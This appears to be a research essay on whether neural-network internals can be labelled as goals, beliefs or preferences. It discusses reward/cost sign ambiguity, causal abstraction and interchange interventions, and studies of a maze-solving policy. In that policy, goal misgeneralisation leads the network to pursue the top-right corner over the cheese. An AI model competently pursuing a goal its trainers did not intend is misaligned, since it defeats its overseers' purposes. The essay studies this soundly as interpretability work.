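Armstrong says that this is almost exactly the indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The difference is that the robot's selector would open a different door if the preference cable carried a different image. But in both cases all the decision-making happens in the planner, and the part labelled "preferences" contains nothing that we would recognise as a want.

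An observer can also move the boundaries the other way, so that the preferences include nearly the whole agent. In the robot, X, Y and the multiplication then all count as preferences, and the selector only compares the two products. On this reading, the robot wants to open the left door to degree 0.27 and the right door to degree 0.16, and it opens the one it wants more. This is the greedy planner, and it has the same fault as the greedy reading of the chess network, since any mistake the robot makes about the food counts as a preference. The anti-greedy planner has the same boundaries, but the products measure how much the robot dislikes each door, and the selector picks the one it dislikes more.

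Strictly, the required arrows rule out both labellings for this robot, because no separate beliefs module feeds the comparison. But this protection is weak. If an engineer added a wire from the camera to the comparison circuit, an observer could call the wire "beliefs" and the labels would fit again, even if the circuit hardly used the signal.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right labels

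Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for the earlier task of choosing a mechanism that fits the observed behaviour. Angels who push particles in imitation of general relativity would produce the same motions as the theory itself. Similarly, a program could contain any number of extra calculations that never affect its output. A preference for short descriptions gets rid of both the angels and the extra calculations. It may not settle the choice between matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two equivalent formulations of quantum theory, but this doesn't matter for predictions.

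Armstrong claims that a "desired graph" plus simplicity does not give good results for labels. We can see why by dividing the description of a labelled mechanism into two parts, one describing the mechanism and the other assigning labels to its pieces. The observer already knows the mechanism, so the first part is the same for every labelling, and simplicity can favour one labelling over another only through the second part.

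The second part favours crude labels. If a mechanism has 100 components and each can go into any of three modules, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and it takes about 158 bits to specify an arbitrary one. But the labelling "everything after the input cables is the selector" takes one short sentence however many components there are. Simplicity is even less useful for choosing between two labellings that differ only in swapping the labels of X and Y. Each can be described as the other plus the instruction "swap these two labels", so the lengths of their shortest descriptions can differ by only a few bits.

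Armstrong says that his paper with Mindermann shows this, but its theorems are about planners and reward functions, not labelled parts of a known mechanism, so they don't strictly cover this case. The argument about swapping labels carries over easily, because it again uses a short operation that turns one answer into another. It is less clear that a reasonable labelling must be much longer than a crude one. The 158-bit figure is for an arbitrary division of the components, and a division that followed boundaries already in the program could take far fewer bits to describe.

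### A store that holds 3 and 7

Another ambiguity remains even if everyone agrees where the boundaries are and which module holds the preferences. Suppose this module stores one number for each of two actions, 3 for going left and 7 for going right. The selector picks the action with the larger number, so the agent goes right.

If we read the numbers as rewards, the reward function is r = (3, 7) and the selector is a planner p that maximises reward. We can also read them as costs, which makes the reward function −r = (−3, −7) and the selector −p, which picks the action with the lowest reward. Since −7 is lower than −3, the agent still goes right, but on this reading it gets the worst available result instead of the best.

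A researcher might hope to decide between the readings by writing new numbers into the store and watching what the agent does.

| Numbers in the store (left, right) | Rewards on the first reading | Maximiser goes | Rewards on the second reading | Minimiser goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 3, 7 | right | −3, −7 | right |
| 7, 3 | 7, 3 | left | −7, −3 | left |
| 4, −2 | 4, −2 | left | −4, 2 | left |

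The two readings agree in every row, and they would agree however many rows we added. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R), for every reward function R. Let r be any set of numbers that the researcher writes into the store, and put −r in place of R in the rule:

(−p)(−r) = p(−(−r)) = p(r).

The left side is what the agent does on the second reading, and the right side is what it does on the first. Since this holds for any r, rewriting the store cannot distinguish the two readings. If two of the numbers are equal, both readings have a tie, and the mechanism breaks it the same way. The proof does not require p to be a maximiser, so it also applies to a planner that looks ten moves ahead or one with human biases.

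Proposition 8 paired every decomposition of a policy with its negative, and the same pairing holds here for a mechanism that we can take apart and alter. Rewriting the store excludes some accounts of the agent, such as the constant planner, which would go right whatever the numbers were. But it doesn't exclude the second reading, which reverses the sign of whatever is in the store. If we insisted that the numbers were rewards, a single observation would refute the minimiser. So the experiment can only test a translation of the numbers together with an account of the selector.

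Other translations work too. Let g be any reversible way of turning the stored numbers into rewards, and pair it with a planner that undoes g and then applies p. This planner receives g(r) and does what p would have done with r. If g doubles every number, the two readings differ only in scale and agree about what the agent wants. But suppose the store has numbers for tea, coffee and juice, and the agent takes the drink with the largest number. An observer could read each number as the reward for the *next* drink on the list, with juice followed by tea. On this reading, when coffee has the largest number, the agent wants juice but takes coffee, because its planner always takes the drink before the one it wants. This account is bizarre, but it fits the agent's behavior however the stored numbers are changed.

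In Alice's Program II, the minus sign moved between her beliefs and her wants, while her selector stayed rational. In the store, it moves between the wants and the selector. An agent with all three modules has three places where a sign could change, and changing any two of them leaves the mechanism the same. Program II therefore has four such readings. If we assume that Alice's selector maximises, two remain, one in which she wants to win and one in which she wants to lose. If we assume instead that the number in her program is her chance of winning, we are again left with one of each. We need both assumptions to determine what she wants.

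Most people would dismiss the minimiser at once. Programmers often store costs and pick the smallest, but a program that stored costs and picked the largest would look like a mistake. This is a good reason to prefer the first reading, but it assumes that the agent does not systematically defeat its own ends. We can't get this assumption about the agent's rationality from the selector, which compares two numbers in the same way on either reading.

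### Preferences that are not a part of the agent

A commenter on *Learning human preferences* doubted that any part of an agent has to correspond to its preferences. Perhaps the agent has parameters a, b, c, d, …, and its preferences are f(a, b, c, d, …), where f is a function that only onlookers compute. Preferences would then be a way of interpreting the agent, and nothing in its code would correspond to them, however well its programmer had named the variables.

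A delivery robot could be designed to turn back when its battery falls below 30%, slow down within two metres of a person, and take a ramp instead of the stairs if the detour is under a minute. An onlooker could work out from these numbers how much delay the robot accepts to avoid various risks. But the robot never calculates this trade-off, and an engineer who searched its code would find no component that values safety.

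The commenter also wondered whether a "white box" might be any program with the right behaviour, but Armstrong means the robot's actual source code. If any such program counted, one could always write a version that calculates f and deletes the result, so that the program contained the preferences without their affecting what it did. An observer can't add a calculation to the robot's actual code just to have something to label.

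Armstrong agrees with the commenter on the main point. He says that we use preferences to try to interpret the robot, just as people use them to interpret one another. The programmer could label the variables, but a different labelling might be clearer or more useful for our purposes. He adds that preferences might turn out to be a "natural" abstraction once somebody has worked on defining what they naturally are.

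This is a large concession, but it strengthens his argument for ambiguity. There are only finitely many ways to label the parts of a finite mechanism, but there is no limit to the functions that observers could compute from those parts. If f is one of these functions, so is −f. An observer who says that f gives the agent's preferences therefore has to justify choosing f, and the mechanism alone does not justify that choice.

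The preferences may still be real. A ship's centre of gravity is also a function of its parts, and it may lie in empty space inside the hull. Engineers can still calculate it correctly or incorrectly, because physics defines it exactly and explains why that quantity matters rather than some other. Preferences lack an agreed definition of this kind. The objection also means that researchers who search a network and find no goal component have not shown that the network has no goal, since the goal might depend on many parts without being any one of them.

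### Whether the natural boundaries give the shortest description

Armstrong had said that shrinking beliefs and preferences to conduits gives a simpler description, because the observer doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the modules. Another objection in the discussion was that specifying boundaries adds very little to the description, while using modules shortens it a great deal. For example, a program built from a few reusable pieces is shorter than a version of the same program full of copied and pasted code.

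This objection is partly right. If a program already consists of eight modules, there are only 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to assign three labels to them. Specifying one of these takes at most 13 bits, compared with 158 bits for 100 components that aren't grouped into modules. The crude labelling might still be shorter to describe, but not by much.

Armstrong replied that the modules that best simplify a program probably aren't the ones that best separate preferences from everything else, and he called this the result of the Occam's razor paper. That overstates what the paper proves, since the relevant claim is only Conjecture 9. But reusable code gives him some support. Suppose the door-opening robot has to recognise apples, both to estimate the chance of finding one and to decide how much it would like one. The shortest program would use a single apple-recognising routine for both purposes. That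 routine would belong to neither the beliefs nor the preferences alone, so the division that saves the most code would not separate the two.

The objector answered with the example of a hockey game, in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. The change is easier to describe if we keep a team's preferences separate from the rest of its play. Suppose that each of a team's six players follows 20 rules that mention a particular net. A description with a separate entry for the net the team is attacking needs only one correction after the switch, instead of 120. The objector added that preferences help us predict how people will change their plans when they learn something new, and that if humans find an abstraction useful, this is evidence that an AI will too.

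Armstrong's answer was that humans have a *theory of mind*, a set of assumptions about what goes on in other people's heads. When a speaker freezes on stage, for example, we immediately conclude that he is afraid. These assumptions make certain divisions of an agent seem simple to us, but the divisions may not be simple for an observer who lacks them. Armstrong conceded that they might be, and said the question was worth investigating empirically. In his optimistic scenario, an algorithm needs only a few structural assumptions to learn human theory of mind and sort a brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

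The hockey example is a good argument against moving the boundaries. If we described the team as greedy, with a separate want for every action of every player, we would have to revise a long list of wants whenever the teams switched ends, even though only the target net had changed. So when a description has to cover changes of target, simplicity can favour the boundary we would call natural. But the entry for the target only identifies which net the team's play is directed at. Adding that the team wants to score there and plays well would lengthen the description about as much as adding that it wants not to score there and plays badly.

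## Whether interventions can settle the labels

One possible reply to the argument from ambiguous labels is that a researcher can change the inside of a neural network at any time, without waiting for the agent's goal to change on its own. On this view, a component is the goal if changing it changes the agent's behaviour in the way a change of goal would.

Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen when someone asks for a cup and to the garage when someone asks for a hammer. A researcher suspects that one group of neurons holds the robot's target. She records their activations while the robot fetches a hammer. Then she asks for a cup and, partway through the computation, overwrites those neurons with the recorded values. The robot should go to the garage if the neurons hold its target, but still go to the kitchen if they hold something else, such as the battery's charge.

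To say what the robot "should" do, the researcher needs a hypothesis about how a target leads to behaviour and a way to tell which target the recorded activations represent. The theory of causal abstraction makes both explicit.

### Swapping one value between two runs

*Causal abstraction* is a relation between a complicated system and a simpler algorithm that describes it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply it to neural networks in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "target", and an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The algorithm abstracts the network under that map if, whenever she sets some activations, lets the network finish and translates the result, she gets what the algorithm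 gives when she sets the corresponding variable to the corresponding value.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which the researcher performed on the robot. She runs the network on a *base* input and replaces one internal state with the value it has on a second, *source* input. She then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match.

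Geiger and colleagues give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

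The proposed algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". We first try the map that reads V₁ from h₁ and V₂ from h₂. We take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, and replace the base value of V₁ with the source value. In the algorithm, this makes V₁ true, and V₂ is already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too low for the network to output "true".

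The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer only rotates the inputs by that angle. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back, she gets two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. She can swap the first and then rotate again to get values for h₁ and h₂.

| What she swaps | h₁ and h₂ afterwards | Sum | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | false | true |
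| The first rotated coordinate | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true | true |

With the rotated map, the results of all the other swaps also match the algorithm. So the failed swap ruled out the algorithm combined with the original map, but not the algorithm itself.

Since trying maps one at a time is slow, Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, in which a computer gradually adjusts a rotation to make the network and the algorithm agree on as many swaps as possible. They tried it on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. For a network trained on this task, the search found a rotation with 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

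### A map for any algorithm

A search that can try many maps might find one that fits an algorithm the network does not run. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we place no limit on the map, one always exists. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can show, given five assumptions:

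- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with all finite texts.
- Every layer is *input-injective*, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without ties.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
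- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that re-expresses a layer's activations as an equal number of new coordinates, chosen so that no two states the network can reach share a value on any coordinate. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the whole state. Because the layers are input-injective, that coordinate is enough to work out what value any variable of the algorithm would have at that point, even if nothing in the network resembles the variable.

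If the researcher replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, she usually gets a mixture of serial numbers that no ordinary run produces. She has to turn this mixture back into activations before the network can continue, and nothing so far determines which ones. The proof uses activations that lead the network to the output the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough real numbers to give each mixture its own.

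So the map alone produces the match between algorithm and network, as the constant planner alone produces the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Sutter and colleagues do not discuss goals, but their theorem seems to apply to decompositions. We could write two decompositions of one policy as algorithms, each with one variable that holds the rewards of the available actions and a later step that chooses among them. Both algorithms have the same outputs. If the theorem's assumptions hold, both abstract the network, even if the agent wants something under one and avoids it under the other.

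The assumptions are fairly mild. Input-injectivity can fail, for example because many networks replace negative activations with zero, which discards information. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, have the property with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in a language model if some word is never the top choice, whatever the activations, though this seems to be rare in practice.

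The construction is less realistic because it requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every state that swaps can produce. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to find out what researchers can learn in practice. The simplest reads each variable directly from a set of neurons. A linear map may first rotate or reflect the activations, as in the example above. A non-linear map passes them through another neural network, which the researcher can run backwards after a swap.

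The network tested on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network computes the equalities early and then no longer keeps them in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

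The result for language models is more extreme. In *indirect object identification*, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training.

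The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task. Presumably the experiment still works on them because the researchers score only runs with a swap, and every swap passes through the map. They trained each map on a million swaps, so the map could learn to supply the answer itself. The largest model did not begin to learn the task until about 3,000 training steps, but a complex enough map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage before and after that.

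These experiments do not show that researchers can fit every algorithm. One candidate for hierarchical equality copies the first item to an inner variable and does the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but could not exceed 55% on the full set of 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small for the complicated function their proof requires.

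The successful maps also worked on sentences that were not used to train them, which a list of memorised answers would not do. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot explain this, and list it among the limitations of their work. But those sentences reused names from the training set. When they tested a map on names it had not been trained on, it failed for the random model, while for the trained model a non-linear map remained perfect and a linear one did reasonably well.

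Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. But testing on unseen data does not always reveal a bad map. The items in hierarchical equality are random lists of numbers, so the test inputs were all new, yet the random network still scored over 80%.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps also suit the way networks compute. Neurons add up weighted activations, so the next layer can read a value in a single step if it lies along one direction. A linear map therefore extracts information in a form the network could easily use, whereas a complicated map might extract information that the rest of the network never uses.

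Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task is to decide whether "a and b, or b and c" is true, given three conditions a, b and c. An algorithm can evaluate the two halves separately and then combine the results, or it can use the equivalent formula "b, and either a or c". They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's inner variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another network to hold the second algorithm's inner variables there.

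| Algorithm built into the network | Accuracy for that algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for the other, linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves joined | about 100% | about 75% | nearly perfect for both |
| "b, and either a or c" | about 100% | about 65% | perfect for both |

The test identifies the right algorithm only when the maps are linear. This is good evidence that interventions can help tell algorithms apart under that restriction, but the researchers had put the variables into individual neurons, so a linear map was bound to find them. If an ordinary network encoded a variable differently, a linear map might miss it, and the test might then select an algorithm that the network does not run.

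The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear "onion" representations. It also notes that, at the time, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Some features in these models need several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle, but a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains it.

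Sutter and colleagues found similar evidence. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, while complex maps were nearly perfect from the start. They say that this inclines them towards linear encoding but that they cannot formalize the intuition. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so.

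A perfect score with a linear map can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as when "dog" replaces "mammal". They found a rotation with 100% accuracy for an algorithm whose inner variable represents whether the first word entails the second. Further analysis showed that the component it picked out stored the identities of the two words, from which the model could work out the entailment later. In the hierarchical equality task, by contrast, they could not break the stored equalities down into the items compared. Goals could be mislabeled in the same way. Neurons that pass the test for "target" might store the request and the time of day, from which the robot works out its target later.

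*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns that an observed effect may reflect properties of the intervention procedure. A swap can put a network into a state that never occurs when it runs normally. If the robot goes to the garage after its neurons are overwritten, the change may have acted through a pathway that plays no part in its usual choices.

### Many explanations with simple maps

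Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either, even in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions and then listed every explanation they could. They analysed one of these networks in two ways. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

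In the first analysis, they looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, then assigned a logical operation to each neuron. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of placing them in the network with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

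When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit analysis and from 8 to 3,700 in the intervention analysis. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, presumably because this left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

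These networks and their tasks are tiny, so we can't infer from the counts how many explanations a language model has. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to explain why. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation only because it has one more node.

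The explanations differ in two ways, and both occur in a network described in the paper's appendix. One of the network's neurons takes different values depending on how many inputs are true. If an analyst sets the threshold for counting its activation as 0 or 1 at −0.003, the neuron separates the case in which both inputs are true from all the others. If she sets it at 0.321, the neuron separates the case in which both are false. These readings attribute different intermediate steps to the network, and they differ in which differences between inputs matter at that point.

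Two of the algorithms that fit the same network are "at least one, and not both" and "not either both or neither". Méloux and colleagues found that both algorithms fit the same pairs of neurons. The first has inner variables for "at least one" and "not both", and the second has their opposites, "neither" and "both". The algorithms differ only in that 0 and 1 are swapped in these variables, and the final step compensates.

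### Uncertainty about the algorithm and about its labels

An observer is *uncertain about the algorithm* if the remaining hypotheses disagree about which information the network stores, or about what happens when someone changes it. She is *uncertain about the labels* if the hypotheses agree on all of this and differ only in what they call the stored values. Once she knows how the network encodes information, more interventions can in principle reduce her uncertainty about the algorithm, but they cannot reduce her uncertainty about the labels.

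Interventions can't settle the labels for the same reason that both the reward and cost readings of a store still fit however its numbers were rewritten. Any variable can be relabelled with a reversible function g, and the description still fits if its later steps undo g. Here the alignment map changes too, returning g(v) wherever it used to return v. An intervention that used to count as setting the variable to c now counts as setting it to g(c), and the output is the same as before. Because the label and the translation of every intervention change together, no experiment on the network can provide evidence for one version over the other.

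Restricting the map to linear functions does not rule out the reversal, because reversing the sign of every coordinate is a linear operation and one of the reflections that Sutter and colleagues' linear maps allow. Interchange interventions are even less suited to detecting the reversal than other kinds, because the researcher copies a value from one run into another without having to say what it means.

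When Méloux and colleagues interpreted circuits, they left out explanations that only swapped 0 and 1, to avoid trivial over-counting. This is sensible for logical functions, because "the first input is true" and "the first input is not false" describe the same fact. But "the robot wants to reach the garage" and "the robot wants to avoid the garage and always fails" cannot both be true. If these are two readings of the same stored value, the difference between them is what matters most to somebody who wants to help the robot, even though it can be ignored in logic.

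Interventions can still rule out many readings. They rule out the indifferent planner for any store whose contents affect what the agent does, and they can show that a supposed target is a record of the battery's charge. They do not rule out the greedy reading of the chess network, because overwriting a move's score changes the network's choice just as a changed desire for that move would. Even if interventions reveal a desired outcome earlier in the computation, an algorithm that starts from the scores may be a correct but less detailed description of the same network.

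Sutter and colleagues' theorem resembles the no-free-lunch result because in both, the observer can choose freely how to connect a hypothesis with the evidence, and then almost anything fits. The free choice is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's result and the alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Limiting the choice of map requires an assumption about how the network encodes information, which is a fact about the network that researchers can investigate. They can build algorithms into networks and see which maps recover them, test maps on new names, and check whether later layers read the information in the proposed form. These tests have not yet proved that linear maps are right, but they can make them more or less plausible. Knowing the encoding does not settle the choice between a reward and a cost, which still depends on an assumption about the agent's rationality.

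Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, rather than seeking a unique one. This works well for someone who only wants the robot to go to the garage. She can overwrite the neurons and get the result she expects, whether they represent a place the robot wants to reach or one it wants to avoid. But it doesn't work if she wants to take the robot where it would like to be, even if she can take it anywhere, because the two readings imply different destinations.

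## What has been located in trained networks

A maze-solving network is the closest real counterpart to the robot that fetches cups and hammers. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) overwrote some of the network's activations while it ran, and it then often headed for a place they chose. They describe this as the first time, to their knowledge, that anyone had pinpointed goal representations inside a trained network that chooses actions. The result is early and the network is small, with 3.5 million parameters, but the paper gives enough detail to ask whether what they found is a goal.

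### The cheese and the corner

At each step the network receives a picture of a maze and moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, each containing a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The trainers always put the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 block at the top right, so a network would have earned much the same reward whether it learned to go to the cheese or to the top right.

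When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes moves past it towards the top-right corner. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 runs through mazes with a *decision square*, where the network had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the runs. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner, more steps from the decision square, or farther from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because how quickly the network can reach the cheese depends on the number of steps.

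Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has two goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. The behaviour is also consistent with a network that always has the goal of reaching cheese but often fails to detect it from a distance. By Theorem 1, we can't tell from the runs which account is right, so we have to look at the mechanism.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that lines up roughly with the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues displayed the channels as pictures and found 11 in which the high values appeared where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

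They then tested these channels with interchange interventions, replacing the activations in all 11 with values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even though the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the network should behave as if the cheese in its maze had moved to where it is in the second.

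Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely action at the decision square changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mostly through the cheese's position, but the 11% shows that they also carry something else.

A smaller test on 30 mazes used 11 randomly chosen channels as a control. The figures are the average change in the network's action probabilities over all free squares of a maze.

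| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increases the effect only in the first row. The difference is modest, and Mini and colleagues admit it is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. They suggest the channels they picked may influence the network's actions more than most channels do, so any disturbance to them would change its behavior more.

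### Editing one number

In the paper's best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They picked a location in the maze and set the corresponding cell in channel 55 to +5.5. The network then often went to that location instead of the cheese.

To measure how well this works across a whole maze, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a square that is *t* steps away, they multiplied the probabilities of the *t* actions that lead directly to it and took the *t*-th root:

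(π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t).

This is a typical probability per step, so distant squares do not score lower just because they are farther away. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the network would take ten correct steps in a row only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still reach the square after detours.

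Putting real cheese on a square drew the network there more reliably than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, which they did not find. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the network's tendency to head for that corner still affected where it went.

They did not identify any channels for the corner. There may be none, since a network can head up and to the right without representing where anything is. The tendency would then exist only in the weights, and editing a location stored in the activations would not replace it.

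### A goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but a map of where the cheese is sounds more like a belief. If the channels are a belief, they represent the cheese's position, and the later layers use this information to pursue the goal of reaching cheese. They could also represent the network's target location, which the earlier layers set when they detect cheese, and in that case they are a goal.

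Both readings fit all the edits that they report.

| Edit | What the network did | If the channels hold a belief | If the channels hold a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in values from a maze with cheese at L | Often acted as if its cheese were at L | It thinks the cheese is at L | It is aiming for L |
| Raised one activation at L | Often went to L, past the real cheese | It thinks there is cheese at L | It is aiming for L |
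| Did either of these with L far from the corner | Sometimes ignored L | It prefers the corner to distant cheese | The corner is the stronger target |

The third row fits the belief reading but does not favour it. The network also ignores real cheese far from the corner, so an edit that creates a false belief in cheese should reproduce this behaviour, and the edit does. But the same result would also follow if seeing cheese sets a target that competes with the corner, because real cheese and an edited target would then lose the competition in the same places.

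Elsewhere, researchers treat results of this kind as evidence of belief. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how interpretability researchers establish that a network has an internal model of its environment. They find features that seem to represent the state of the world, change them, and check that the network's policy changes "as if the world state had changed". The maze channels pass this test. Researchers seem to report them as a goal or as part of a world model depending on which one they were looking for.

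Mini and colleagues also changed many activations at once. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes the network behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not change how often the network sought cheese.

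These results count against a third reading, on which the vector represents how much the network wants cheese. Such a desire should not depend on where the cheese is, and increasing it should have made the network go to the cheese more often. The results don't distinguish the other two readings. Both predict that adding the vector would have little effect, because it would only repeat information about cheese the network had already detected, or set a target that was already set.

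The same problem arises with a vector for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. They suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going there and that the vector raises this priority. But the extreme corner can be reached only in the altered maze, so the vector might instead represent the fact that a path there exists.

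On the goal reading, Mini and colleagues found one of the network's goals and partly controlled it. On the belief reading, they found information that serves a goal but not the goal itself, which lies in how the later layers turn the cheese's position into moves.

### How to tell them apart

The two readings are hard to separate because, in training, the cheese was always worth reaching. An experimenter could separate them by training a new network on mazes that contain both cheese and a gem, where only the cheese earns a reward on a white background and only the gem earns one on a grey background. She would look for channels that track the cheese on a white background, then check whether they still track it on a grey one.

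| Test | If the channels hold a belief about the cheese | If the channels hold a target |
|---|---|---|
| Grey background, no edit | High values at the cheese | High values at the gem |
| Grey background, location L written in | Still goes to the gem | Goes to L |
| White background, location L written in | Goes to L | Goes to L |

The last row is essentially the experiment that Mini and colleagues performed, and it is the only row in which the predictions agree.

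The new network might store where the cheese is and where to go in separate channels, which would let the experimenter distinguish them, as the original experiments could not. But this would not show which of the two the original network's channels represent. Nothing in its training required it to store them separately, so the same channels may represent both, and there may be no fact about which label is correct.

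Even if the channels held a target, the experiment would reduce only our uncertainty about the algorithm. We would still have to assume that the network is trying to reach the target rather than avoid it.

### A language model in a maze

More recently, Arghal and colleagues studied the language model that sometimes picked up a useless key in grid mazes, and they also looked for information about the maze in its activations. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, received each maze as text and reasoned in writing before it moved. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small network that takes some of the model's activations and the coordinates of a square and guesses whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

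The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares away even in the largest mazes. Arghal and colleagues call the resulting map the agent's beliefs about its environment. They therefore label the decoded position of the goal square a belief, while Mini and colleagues label the position of the cheese a goal representation.

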